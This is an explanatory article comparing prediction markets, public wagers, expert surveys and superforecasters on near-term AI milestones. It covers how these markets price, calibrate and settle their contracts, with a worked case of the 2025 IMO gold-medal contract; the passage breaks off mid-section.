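# Public bets and prediction markets on near-term AI milestones, and how their accuracy compares with experts and superforecasters

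## The markets, the wagers and the panels they are compared with

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Traders now bet on milestones in artificial intelligence, such as which company will own the top-ranked model at the end of the month, when OpenAI will release its next model, and whether an AI system will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students. Other people forecast the same kinds of event without trading. Researchers answer surveys, panels of practised forecasters submit probabilities, and occasionally two people bet money against each other in public. Anyone can later check these forecasts against what happened and compare the groups' accuracy. The result depends a good deal on who was in each group, what they stood to lose,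 and how their opinions were turned into a number.

A contract might pay $1 if an AI system wins gold at the next olympiad, with a Yes share selling for 30¢. The buyer makes 70¢ if the system wins and loses 30¢ if it doesn't. A buyer who puts the probability at p therefore expects to make p × 70¢ − (1 − p) × 30¢, or p × $1 − 30¢. Ignoring fees, buying makes sense only for someone who thinks a win is more than 30% likely. Someone who thinks it less likely can buy a No share for about 70¢. This is why people read a price of 30¢ as a probability of 30%.

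*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) describes the standard election contract in the same terms, and adds that the link from price to belief depends on how beliefs and stakes are spread among the traders. So the 30% is a reasoned convention, not a measurement. The contract also needs written rules on what counts as gold, and a decision under those rules on whether Yes or No pays, called the settlement. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), calls this kind of contract an "event contract". No statute defines the term, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), but the agency has used it since at least 2008.

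### Three platforms

Manifold uses a play-money currency, mana (Ṁ), that users cannot cash out, so those who lose a bet lose some standing on the site but no dollars. Anyone can write a question, and the person who wrote it normally settles it too. The site suits narrow technical questions about AI, which a commercial exchange would have little reason to list. Dollar totals for the industry exclude Manifold.

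Polymarket takes real-money bets in cryptocurrency on two exchanges. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) distinguishes Polymarket International, which the CFTC does not regulate and which Americans can reach through a VPN, from Polymarket US, a newer exchange under CFTC supervision. In April 2026 the international exchange traded $9 billion and the American one $1.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026) puts the American exchange's October volume at about $14.77 billion and also mentions a reported federal investigation into the company.

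Kalshi takes real money too, and the CFTC regulates it. It couldn't list election contracts until a month before the November 2024 election, and it added sports later. By late September 2026, it accounted for 80.5% of the $19.46 billion traded on prediction markets in a week, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026).

Totals for the industry go out of date within weeks. Pew put combined trading on Kalshi and Polymarket International at under $5 billion for September 2025 and about $24 billion for April 2026. For October 2026, the investor a16z counted $123.6 billion across the industry. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports that figure on an AI-written news site, but it is consistent with ReadWrite's weekly count. Basis Desk gives growth of 58% over September, which implies about $78 billion for that month, or about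 $18 billion a week. For scale, Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counted $2.7 billion of trading on the year's US elections.

Such volumes overstate the money at risk. Pew and a16z both report notional volume, which Pew defines as counting each contract at the $1 it would pay if correct, whatever the trader paid. The 30¢ share on the olympiad would count as $1.

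Kalshi's legal position is unsettled. The company argues that its sports contracts are federal derivatives and therefore exempt from state gambling laws. In April 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi, as Grigera Naón reported in *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June* (2026). In August another appeals court sided with Nevada, ruling that trading these contracts is gambling, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win*. By 9 November three appeals courts had split two to one and three petitions were pending at the Supreme Court, according to Vladeck's *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026). The CFTC has backed the exchanges. By June it had sued nine states to stop them regulating prediction markets, as CBS News reported in *Some states want to regulate prediction markets. Should the feds let them?*,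 and in late October it sued Utah. A day later Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies.

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule for reviewing contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful conduct, and exchanges may not list those that the agency finds contrary to the public interest, as CoinLab reported in *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). A contract on an AI benchmark score or a model's release date seems to fall outside these categories, but the exchange that lists it may still be barred from some states because of its football contracts.

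### How little of the trading concerns AI

Sports, politics and cryptocurrency made up 91% of trading on Kalshi and 90% on Polymarket between July 2024 and spring 2026, according to Pew. The remaining tenth or so includes AI, the weather and bets on what public figures will say in speeches. For the week of 12–18 January 2026, Cross's *Kalshi, Polymarket Break Records in $5.9B Week for Prediction Markets* lists $1.79 million under Kalshi's Science and Technology category, less than 0.1% of the platform's $2.15 billion total. Some AI contracts may be listed under Companies instead, but that category came to only $3.1 million.

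Trading volumes are larger on Polymarket than on Kalshi. Both exchanges run a monthly contest on who will top a public leaderboard of AI models, and DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* compares their volumes. Kalshi's contracts name the model rather than the company. In January 2026, the contract on Google drew $28.97 million on Polymarket, while the one on Google's Gemini 3 Pro drew $1.54 million on Kalshi. The month before, the figures were $36.33 million and $471,000. An industry report summarised in DeFi Rate's *New Report* put technology and science contracts on the two platforms together at $123 million a month in 2025, up 1,637% in a year. The leaderboard contests suggest that most of this growth, which began from a small base, happened on Polymarket.

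Research on the exchanges tends not to treat AI as a separate subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) studies how well prices match outcomes in each subject, but it groups Polymarket's technology launches under "Other", with celebrity events and meme markets. A good overall record for prediction markets therefore mostly reflects their accuracy on subjects other than AI.

### Who bets on AI

Evidence about the people who trade on AI questions is indirect. The best demographic data come from Crane and Strumpf, who used anonymised Kalshi records of its election markets in the month before the 2024 vote. Among those traders, 86% were male and half were under 30. People who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume. Elections attract people who may have no interest in contracts on AI benchmarks, so the age and sex figures apply only loosely to AI markets. The concentration of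 trading probably applies better, because it also appears across Polymarket as a whole. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) covers 3.1 million Polymarket wallets (cryptocurrency accounts), of which the top 1% made up 79.2% of financial participation.

Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of January*, a data page on one Polymarket contract, shows 2,909 traders, 30,482 transactions and about $1 million in volume, an average of about ten transactions and $340 per trader. If trading was as concentrated as usual, a few dozen people did most of it.

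Some traders bet with inside information. Semafor reported that OpenAI barred its employees from using confidential information to bet on these platforms, and then fired a worker who broke the rule. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets on the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and other products. Thirteen of the wallets were opened within 40 hours of the unveiling of OpenAI's browser and together bet $309,486 on its launch date. According to The Information, four Polymarket accounts made a total of over $13,000 in December 2025 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th. Good timing does not prove inside knowledge, since some of these traders may have guessed well, so the dismissal is stronger evidence than the bets.

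The traders in these markets are better described as a semi-lay crowd than as the public or as experts. They are a self-selected group of interested people, few of them chosen for expertise or for a forecasting record, though some may have either. A pollster who samples the public reaches many people who have never thought about the question, whereas these traders went looking for it and lose dollars or mana when they are wrong. Nobody checked what they knew before letting them trade. This mix of traders affects how to read a comparison between a market and a panel. A market that beats a panel on a release date may owe its success to one employee with access to the launch calendar, who would have much less of an edge on whether AI will solve a given open problem within five years.

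### Wagers, pools, surveys and panels

In a public wager, two named people agree on an event, a deadline and the stakes. Suppose one stakes $100 on Yes against the other's $300 on No. The first comes out ahead on average if the probability is above 25%, and the second if it is below. If both are betting to make money, the wager shows that the first thinks the probability is above 25% and the second thinks it is below, but not how far from 25% either estimate is. The odds also stay fixed, whereas a market price moves with the news. The parties often care more about their reputation than the money, and a person may accept poor odds to make a point.

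Metaculus users don't trade, although the site is often listed as a prediction market. They enter a probability or a range of dates, and the site combines the entries into a community forecast that gives more weight to recent ones. Users earn points for accuracy, but they can't stake more to move the forecast further, as a confident trader with a large account can do with the price on Polymarket.

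Organisers of expert surveys and panels choose people for their knowledge of AI or a related field and ask them for probabilities or dates. They usually report the median answer, which gives careless and careful respondents equal weight. Respondents generally lose nothing if they are wrong. A one-off survey includes only what respondents knew when they answered, while a market price from a year later reflects another year of news, so a fair comparison uses the market price from the same weeks as the survey.

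A superforecaster is a person selected for a strong record in past forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work in the 2010s, in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The questions covered the sort of risks that intelligence agencies watch, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* Superforecasters therefore earned the title largely on geopolitics and economics, and may have no special knowledge of mathematical benchmarks. The comparisons test, among other things, whether their skill transfers to such subjects. Two projects have put AI questions to both superforecasters and experts: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey begun in 2025 that also includes members of the public.

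### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Scores closer to zero are better. The same 30% forecast scores ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if the event happens. Both rules reward forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. The expected logarithmic score is also best when q equals p.

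The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit, so the two can rank forecasters differently. For example, suppose Anna gives two milestones probabilities of 1% and 90%, Ben gives them 10% and 50%, and both milestones happen. Anna's average Brier score is 0.50 and Ben's is 0.53, so Anna wins narrowly. On the logarithmic score, Anna averages −2.36 and Ben −1.50, so Ben wins easily, because Anna gave only a 1% chance to something that happened. Forecasters have often given AI milestones very low probabilities, so the choice of scoring rule matters more here than it would for elections.

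For the 2024 presidential race, Crane and Strumpf report average daily Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185 for four markets without tight limits on stakes, and 0.241 to 0.252 for three models built on polls. A steady forecast of 58% for the eventual winner would score about 0.18, and a steady 50% would score 0.25. The markets therefore leaned modestly toward the winner, while the models hardly leaned either way. One election is not enough to tell whether an edge of that size came from foresight or luck.

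Calibration measures how closely the probabilities stated across many forecasts match how often the events happen. If a market is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 contracts priced at 30¢ will pay out. A forecaster can be well calibrated without much insight. If 30 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gives each a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster gives 60% to 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10% to the other 60, of which 6 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better Brier score of 0.15, and the forecasts are far more useful for planning.

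Calibration on AI questions is hard to judge because their outcomes are correlated. If AI progresses faster than expected in a given year, contracts on benchmarks, olympiads and company revenue can all resolve Yes. A forecaster who misjudged the pace will then look badly calibrated on dozens of questions because of what is essentially one mistake.

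## How trading sets a price, and how well prices match outcomes

A new contract on Polymarket has no price until one trader's offer for a Yes share and another's offer for a No share add up to $1. In Polymarket's example, one trader offers 60¢ for Yes and another offers 40¢ for No. Their combined $1 matches what the two shares will pay, since one of them must win. The exchange takes the dollar, creates the two shares and gives each trader the one they bid on. Yes now has a price of 60¢. If the second trader had offered only 35¢, the offers would have totaled 95¢ and no trade would have taken place.

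On both Polymarket and Kalshi, unmatched offers stay in a list called the order book. The highest offer to buy Yes is the bid, the lowest offer to sell it is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. With a bid of 34¢ and an ask of 40¢, Polymarket displays the midpoint, 37¢, which readers take as a 37% chance. Nobody can trade at 37¢ until someone posts a better offer, because a buyer has to pay 40¢ and a seller gets only 34¢. If the spread is wider than 10¢, Polymarket shows the price of the last trade instead, which may be days old on a rarely traded contract.

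News moves the price only when somebody acts on it. Suppose 100 Yes shares are on sale at 40¢, another 100 at 43¢ and 500 at 50¢, and a trader reads a technical report and decides the chance of Yes is 48%. She buys the first 200 shares and stops. The ask is now 50¢ and the bid is still 34¢, so the site displays 43¢, the price of her last purchase. If she then posts a bid of 46¢, the displayed price rises to 48¢, the midpoint between the bid and the ask, although no one has traded at that price.

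### Manifold's automated market maker

An order book would usually be empty on a question with five traders, so Manifold combines one with an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price. Manifold fills each bet first against any limit orders, which are standing offers at a chosen probability, and then against the market maker. The market maker trades from a pool of Yes and No shares, and the fee for creating the question funds the initial pool.

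Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, an older document, describes how the system converts a bet into shares. For each mana that someone bets on Yes, the system creates one Yes share and one No share. The No share goes into the pool, and the bettor gets the Yes share plus just enough of the pool's Yes shares to keep a weighted geometric mean of the pool's holdings constant. That mean is Y^w × N^(1−w), where Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No shares in the pool and w is the starting probability chosen by the question's creator. The price per Yes share for a very small purchase is then wN / (wN + (1−w)Y), which equals w when the pool holds equal numbers of each. When w is 50%, the rule reduces to keeping Y × N constant. *Designing Prediction Markets* derives this simpler version from the requirement that the price of one more share match the probability.

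If a pool holds 100 Yes and 100 No shares, the price starts at 50%. Without fees, a Ṁ50 bet on Yes adds 50 shares of each kind to the pool. The product of the two share counts has to stay at 10,000, so with 150 No shares the pool can keep only 66.7 Yes shares. The bettor receives the other 83.3, at an average of Ṁ0.60 each, and the price rises to 150 / (150 + 66.7), or 69%. In a pool ten times as large, the same bet would raise the price only to 52%.

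Pushing the price from 50% to 90% takes Ṁ200 in the small pool and Ṁ2,000 in the large one. A new account starts with Ṁ1,000, so one newcomer can make the outcome of a question with a small pool look almost certain. Anyone who disagrees can bet the price back down at a profit, if they notice. Limit orders let users do this without watching the price. A user who thinks an event has at most a 30% chance can leave an order to bet No at 30%, and the price can't rise past that level until other people's Yes bets have used up the order.

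### Why a price can differ from what traders believe

People who bet more have more influence on a price. In the simplest model, which Crane and Strumpf adopt as a benchmark, the price equals the average belief weighted by dollars. On Kalshi's 2024 election markets, traders who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume. In the main contract, they put 64% of their money on Trump and earned the highest returns of any group. People who traded only once put 73% on Harris and earned the lowest returns, so the price was better in this case because casual bettors had little influence on it.

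This depends on informed traders being able to bet enough. The exchange PredictIt caps each trader at $850 per contract. In the last month of the 2024 race, its average price for Trump was 53%, compared with 57% to 60% on markets without such a cap, and its Brier score of 0.219 was worse than any of theirs. But without a cap, one trader can move the price. A single trader built a reported position of more than $30 million on Trump at Polymarket, where the price averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's. Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much of that gap the position explains. The price of a contract on a model release may depend just as heavily on one trader if that trader works at the company.

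Fees stop people from correcting small pricing errors. Polymarket charges the trader who accepts a waiting offer, and the fee is the number of shares × a rate × p × (1 − p), where p is the price. For technology contracts, a fee table that Polymarket posted ahead of changes due on 20 November 2026 gives a rate of 0.04, and another Polymarket table gives 0.05. On 100 shares at 50¢ the fee is therefore $1.00 or $1.25, so a trader who puts the chance at 51% has no reason to buy. The fee falls as the price nears 0 or $1, to 36¢ or 45¢ on 100 shares at 90¢. Sacra's *Polymarket at $375M/year* estimates that fees in May 2026 averaged about 0.3% of volume on Polymarket and about 1.2% on Kalshi. Where few people trade, the spread between the bid and the ask is usually the larger cost. With a bid of 34¢ and an ask of 40¢, a trader who puts the chance at 36% or 38% would expect to lose money by accepting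 either offer.

Play money weakens the incentive in a different way. Manifold argues that its users compete for prestige and a sense of progress, and that this is enough to produce useful forecasts. Active users have a limited supply of mana, the site's play money, and do choose their bets with some care. But someone who bets as a joke, or out of loyalty to a favourite AI company, risks only mana, which they couldn't have spent elsewhere.

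### Money tied up until settlement

For distant milestones, the wait for settlement may distort prices more than any fee. Suppose a trader gives an event a 60% chance of happening in four years, can earn 5% a year elsewhere, and plans to hold any shares until settlement. A dollar in four years is worth 1 / 1.05⁴, or about 82¢, today. A Yes share is therefore worth 0.60 × 82¢, or about 49¢, and a No share 0.40 × 82¢, or about 33¢. The trader will buy Yes below 49¢ and No below 33¢. A No share costs about $1 minus the price of Yes, so it costs less than 33¢ when Yes costs more than 67¢. If Yes costs between 49¢ and 67¢, the trader does better to earn the 5% elsewhere.

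A trader who gives Yes a probability p and could earn an annual return r elsewhere buys Yes on a T-year contract when it costs less than p / (1 + r)^T, and buys No when Yes costs more than 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T. The gap between these two prices is 1 − 1 / (1 + r)^T, whatever the value of p. At a 5% annual return, the gap is 0.4¢ for a one-month contract, 4.8¢ for one year, 17.7¢ for four years and 38.6¢ for ten.

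The gap matters most for unlikely events. Someone who is certain that an event will not happen within four years values a No share at only 82¢, so they won't buy one until Yes costs more than about 18¢. A few enthusiasts could hold the price at 15¢ while everybody else thought the event impossible. A four-year AI contract at 15¢ is therefore weak evidence that informed people see a 15% chance. Traders who expect others to agree with them soon can shorten their wait by selling before settlement, if they can find a buyer.

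Platforms offset this cost to different degrees. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year, a rate it may change, on cash and open positions to eligible US users who keep an average balance of at least $250. For the trader in the example, this narrows the range of unattractive Yes prices to roughly 56¢ to 62¢ if the contract's price holds steady. As of March 2026, Polymarket paid its 4% on only 13 contracts, which were about elections, national leaders and the war in Ukraine. None were about AI.

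Manifold relies on loans, which let users borrow back 1% to 3% of the value of their positions each day without interest, until their total loans equal their equity (the value of their portfolio minus loans). Subscribers can borrow more at 0.03% a day, about 11.6% a year. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) explains that the site also tried paying 5% annual interest on positions in January 2026, then stopped because users were creating fake questions to collect it. One commenter on that post had responded to a period without free loans by raising their minimum edge for placing a bet from 1.8% to 4%. When traders do this, larger errors remain in the price.

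*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that loans are a poor substitute for interest, because the trader pays for the bet upfront and gets the money back in installments. Its example is a 100-mana bet on a coin flip by someone who values tomorrow's mana 1% less than today's. The bet is worth −6.6 mana to them under the loan system and −0.07 with interest of 1% a day. Nobody discounts real dollars that steeply, but mana has a high opportunity cost when a user could stake it on another question tomorrow.

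### Calibration by subject on Kalshi and Polymarket

Prices could suffer from all these distortions and still match outcomes fairly well. The largest check is *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts up to the end of 2025. For each subject and each length of time before settlement, it fits the equation

logit(actual frequency) = a + b × logit(price),

where logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. If a is close to zero, a slope b of 1 means that prices match frequencies. A slope above 1 means that prices sit too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. The slopes below are for Kalshi, with the Brier score for each subject.

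| Subject | Slope, 12–24 hours before | Slope, 1 week to 1 month before | Slope, over 1 month before | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 0.119 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 0.185 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.174 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 0.156 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 0.172 |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.160 |

Prices were least well calibrated in politics, where the slope of 1.83 means that a contract at 70¢ corresponds to a chance of about 83%. The average gap between price and frequency was 11.7 percentage points in politics and between 0.7 and 2.2 points in the other subjects. Polymarket shows the same pattern, with an average slope of 1.45 for politics and 1.06 for both sports and cryptocurrency. Yet politics also has the best Brier score in the table, because its prices separated winners from losers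 better than those in any other subject, which more than made up for their being too close to 50¢.

Prices more than a month from settlement were too close to 50% in every subject except entertainment. Tying up money until settlement would produce this pattern, because the forgone interest discourages traders from correcting prices that are too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. This can't be the main reason in politics, where the slope is 1.48 even in the last day, when the forgone interest is a tiny fraction of a cent. (A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%.) On Kalshi, the problem was also worst in the largest political trades, with a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* leaves the cause of this difference open, and the difference does not hold up reliably on Polymarket.

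None of these slopes carries over to AI, because the study does not score the "Other" category, which includes Polymarket's technology launches. The study's statistical model also predicts poorly in tests that hold out a whole subject. The price of an AI contract at 70¢ might need the correction for politics, the opposite correction for last-day weather, or no correction.

A single upset is much weaker evidence about accuracy than these averages. In August 2026 both exchanges gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, and she lost by less than half a percentage point (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). Kalshi's founders replied that 5% is not zero. That is a fair point, since ten independent, well-calibrated forecasts of 95% have a 40% chance of including at least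 one miss. But the same defence could be made after any miss, so it is only convincing alongside a record of how often 95% favourites win.

### Thin markets do worse, up to a point

Crane and Strumpf found only one clear defeat for the markets, in the House races, where the least money was at stake. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts six days before the 2024 election, and they drew $236,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. The poll-based model from FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting site, had a Brier score of 0.192, while Kalshi had 0.241, barely better than answering 50% every time. Kalshi did better in only four of the 24 races. A trader who followed the model against Kalshi's prices would have earned 58¢ per dollar staked. In the 19 Senate races, which drew about $10 million, Kalshi scored 0.090 and FiveThirtyEight 0.094.

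The sample covers only six days before one election, and Crane and Strumpf say it is too small to separate the effect of thin trading from a week when prices happened to be inaccurate. The result is still in the direction we would expect if prices improve when traders can win more by correcting them. AI contracts span this whole range of trading volume. Polymarket's monthly leaderboard contests attract as much money as a Senate race or far more, while an obscure benchmark contract may attract less than a House district.

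Manifold's many tiny questions allow a larger test. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* covers the site's settled yes-or-no questions that lasted at least a week and had at least three traders. It compares outcomes with prices three days after a question opened, halfway through, and three days before it settled. Prices were too high by about 8 percentage points early on, 6 halfway and 1 near the end.

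The author could not explain this bias towards Yes. Part of it comes from 6,082 questions about New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which settled Yes. The market maker may also contribute, because early prices cluster around 50% while only about 36% of all questions settle Yes. A question that few people have bet on may still be near its starting price.

Accuracy improved as a question's total trading volume rose to about Ṁ10,000, with most of the gain coming in the first Ṁ1,000. Beyond Ṁ10,000 it stopped improving, and the early and halfway prices were less accurate. Election questions were among the more predictable on the site, which counts against one suggested explanation, that the biggest questions concern elections and sports and are therefore hard to predict. A commenter wondered whether entertaining questions attract bets from people who know little about the subject.

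A simpler possibility is that hard questions attract more bets, because people keep betting while the outcome is in doubt. The analysis uses a question's final volume, which includes bets placed long after the early price it scores. If so, the finding gives no reason to distrust a price just because many people have traded on it.

### What the records contain about AI

No published study of real-money prices appears to examine AI questions separately. The Manifold analysis comes closest, breaking down its results by the topic tags that users attach to questions. For each tag, it reports a skill score, 1 − Brier / (base rate × (1 − base rate)), where the base rate is the share of the tag's questions that settled Yes. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than forecasting the base rate for every question.

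| Manifold tag | Settled questions | Skill, early | Skill, halfway | Skill, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| Sports | 3,412 | 0.169 | 0.287 | 0.517 |
| AI | 4,215 | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| Competition maths | 359 | 0.089 | 0.185 | 0.412 |
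| Mathematics | 400 | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.394 |

On this measure, early prices for AI questions were about as informative as those for sports and less informative than those for US politics. With a base rate of 31.8%, the AI scores imply Brier scores of about 0.18 early on and 0.08 near the end. Prices were more informative for questions about OpenAI than for AI questions in general, perhaps because many OpenAI questions concern products and personnel within a few months. Prices for mathematics questions scored poorly even three days before settlement.

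These figures probably overstate the site's accuracy. Someone reading a live question does not know how many traders it will end up with, or that it will settle in three days. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 settles as soon as it happens, so the price three days before often already reflects rumours of success. When a commenter pointed out that the filters relied on information from after the forecast, the author agreed and found no easy fix. The base rate is also known only afterwards, but using it makes the comparison harder for the market.

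In the same data, prices taken a few days after opening contained almost no information beyond the base rate for questions that ran for about a year. Prices on long-running questions became very informative near the end. An old market close to settlement therefore deserves far more trust than a new one on a milestone years away, even if both show the same percentage.

The shortage of settled questions is worse for the most ambitious milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, identifies the lack of settled forecasts as a basic weakness of efforts to predict AI that can do most economically valuable work. Until such questions settle, nobody can measure how well calibrated the forecasts are.

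### AI systems among the traders

Some of the traders are now AI systems. A typical AI forecaster is a general model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, inside a program that makes it search for evidence, split up the question and estimate a probability. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The answer was 7%, with 212 sources, and it took five minutes and cost $8. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

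Preseen's founder told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander attributes much of this kind of success to speed and diligence. A person may need hours to find one mispriced contract, and can bet only a few thousand dollars on it before the price corrects. An AI system can bet on hundreds of contracts a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat this result, because the system had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. If that account is typical, AI traders improve prices most on neglected contracts.

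The forecasting skill of AI systems is easier to judge on ForecastBench, which puts the same kinds of question to them and to superforecasters. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms, including Manifold and Polymarket, and half from data series such as share prices. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first to rank above superforecasters on the questions from forecasting platforms. However, the human forecasts date from 2024 and cover different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment between the two sets.

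On the platform questions, forecasters also saw the market's price from ten days before their answers were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the price on the due date and found 442 significantly worse. None was clearly better after correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Even copying the older price would have matched or beaten about three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without that price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the price scores 70.9.

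Many of the leading entries gave forecasts very close to the market's. One was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. Dominus notes that this similarity does not prove copying. In a live market, prices move when systems whose estimates differ from the price place bets. A system that merely copied the price would have no reason to bet, because by its own estimate every trade would break even before the fee and lose money after it.

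A more serious worry is that AI forecasters may disagree with the market in the same direction, because many of them run on the same few frontier models. Ten of them buying Yes may represent much less than ten independent opinions. Their record on AI milestones is also largely unknown. Alexander asked both systems for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, verified by monitoring data centres, and got 1% and 2.2%. He did not accept either figure, saying that such an event lies far outside what anyone has tested these systems on, but he admitted that this was convenient for him because he supports the policy.

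The share of trading in AI contracts that comes from such systems is unknown. It is best to treat a price from late 2026 as the result of bets by both people and programs. The older a price is, the safer it is to treat it as a human crowd's view. Human panels are not fully independent either. The superforecasters on ForecastBench also saw market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". On the 57 platform questions that have since settled, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, better than the market's 0.100. But they had seen an earlier version of the market's forecast, which made it easier to improve on.

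## How a contract's rules decide who is paid

A trader can predict a milestone correctly and still lose the bet, because an exchange pays according to the wording of the contract. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, the cutoff for a gold medal. Polymarket had a contract on whether an AI would win IMO gold in 2025, and its last buyers of Yes paid a tenth of a cent per share. The scores were public by then, so traders were forecasting only how the contract would be settled.

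### Who settles

If a Manifold question's creator disappears or makes a clear mistake in settling it, staff or moderators can step in. Otherwise the process can be informal. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* listed several olympiads as possible answers. Its creator, who was new to the site, asked traders whether it was possible to settle one answer and leave the rest open. A user who had just bet Ṁ400 on Yes replied that it was.

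A question's author at least knows what they meant by it. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required credible evidence that people outside the lab had been able to run the model and produce the solutions. The question settled No on 29 July 2025, eight days after DeepMind announced its gold-level score.

Polymarket's international exchange lets people propose an outcome by putting up a bond. If nobody challenges the proposal in time, the contract settles on that outcome. A challenger must also put up a bond, and if the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome. Voters receive rewards for siding with the majority and penalties for voting against it, so they have a reason to guess how others will vote as well as to read the rules. They may also hold shares in the contract they are voting on.

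Kalshi settles its own contracts using the sources named in the rules, so traders have to predict how the company will interpret its own wording, rather than the outcome of a token vote.

None of this matters much when the rules point to an obvious source. Accrue's *Will Other win the 2025 International Math Olympiad?* reproduces the rules of a contract on which country would win. The rules name the IMO's own results page as the source. A tie goes to the United States if it is among the tied teams, and otherwise to the first tied country alphabetically. If no final results appear by 31 August, the contract pays "Other". Orrery's *Resolution Risk*, a data page on the China version of that bet, still carries the warning "Price is not settlement", although it lists the bet as settled Yes.

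### Polymarket's gold-medal contract for 2025

The AI contract had about $1 million in volume from 929 traders, according to Struct. Its rules first state that it pays Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal in the International Math Olympiad" by the end of 2025. They then list two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, and state that the contract pays Yes if either source demonstrates that an AI "has won the challenge/prize", and No otherwise.

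These sentences describe different events. The first is almost impossible to satisfy if read literally, because the IMO gives medals to human contestants under 20, but a looser reading covers any AI that reaches a gold-medal score. The last part of the rules is about winning something that a different organization offers.

Neither named source runs the olympiad. The IMO Grand Challenge, set by a group of AI researchers and mathematicians, requires an open-source system, released before the contest, that writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. The AIMO Prize, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, reserves its largest award for a publicly shared model. Frieder (2025), in *AIMO Remarks*, describes that year's AIMO as one of the largest competitions ever held on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. A lab did not enter the AIMO competition just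 by testing its model on the IMO problems.

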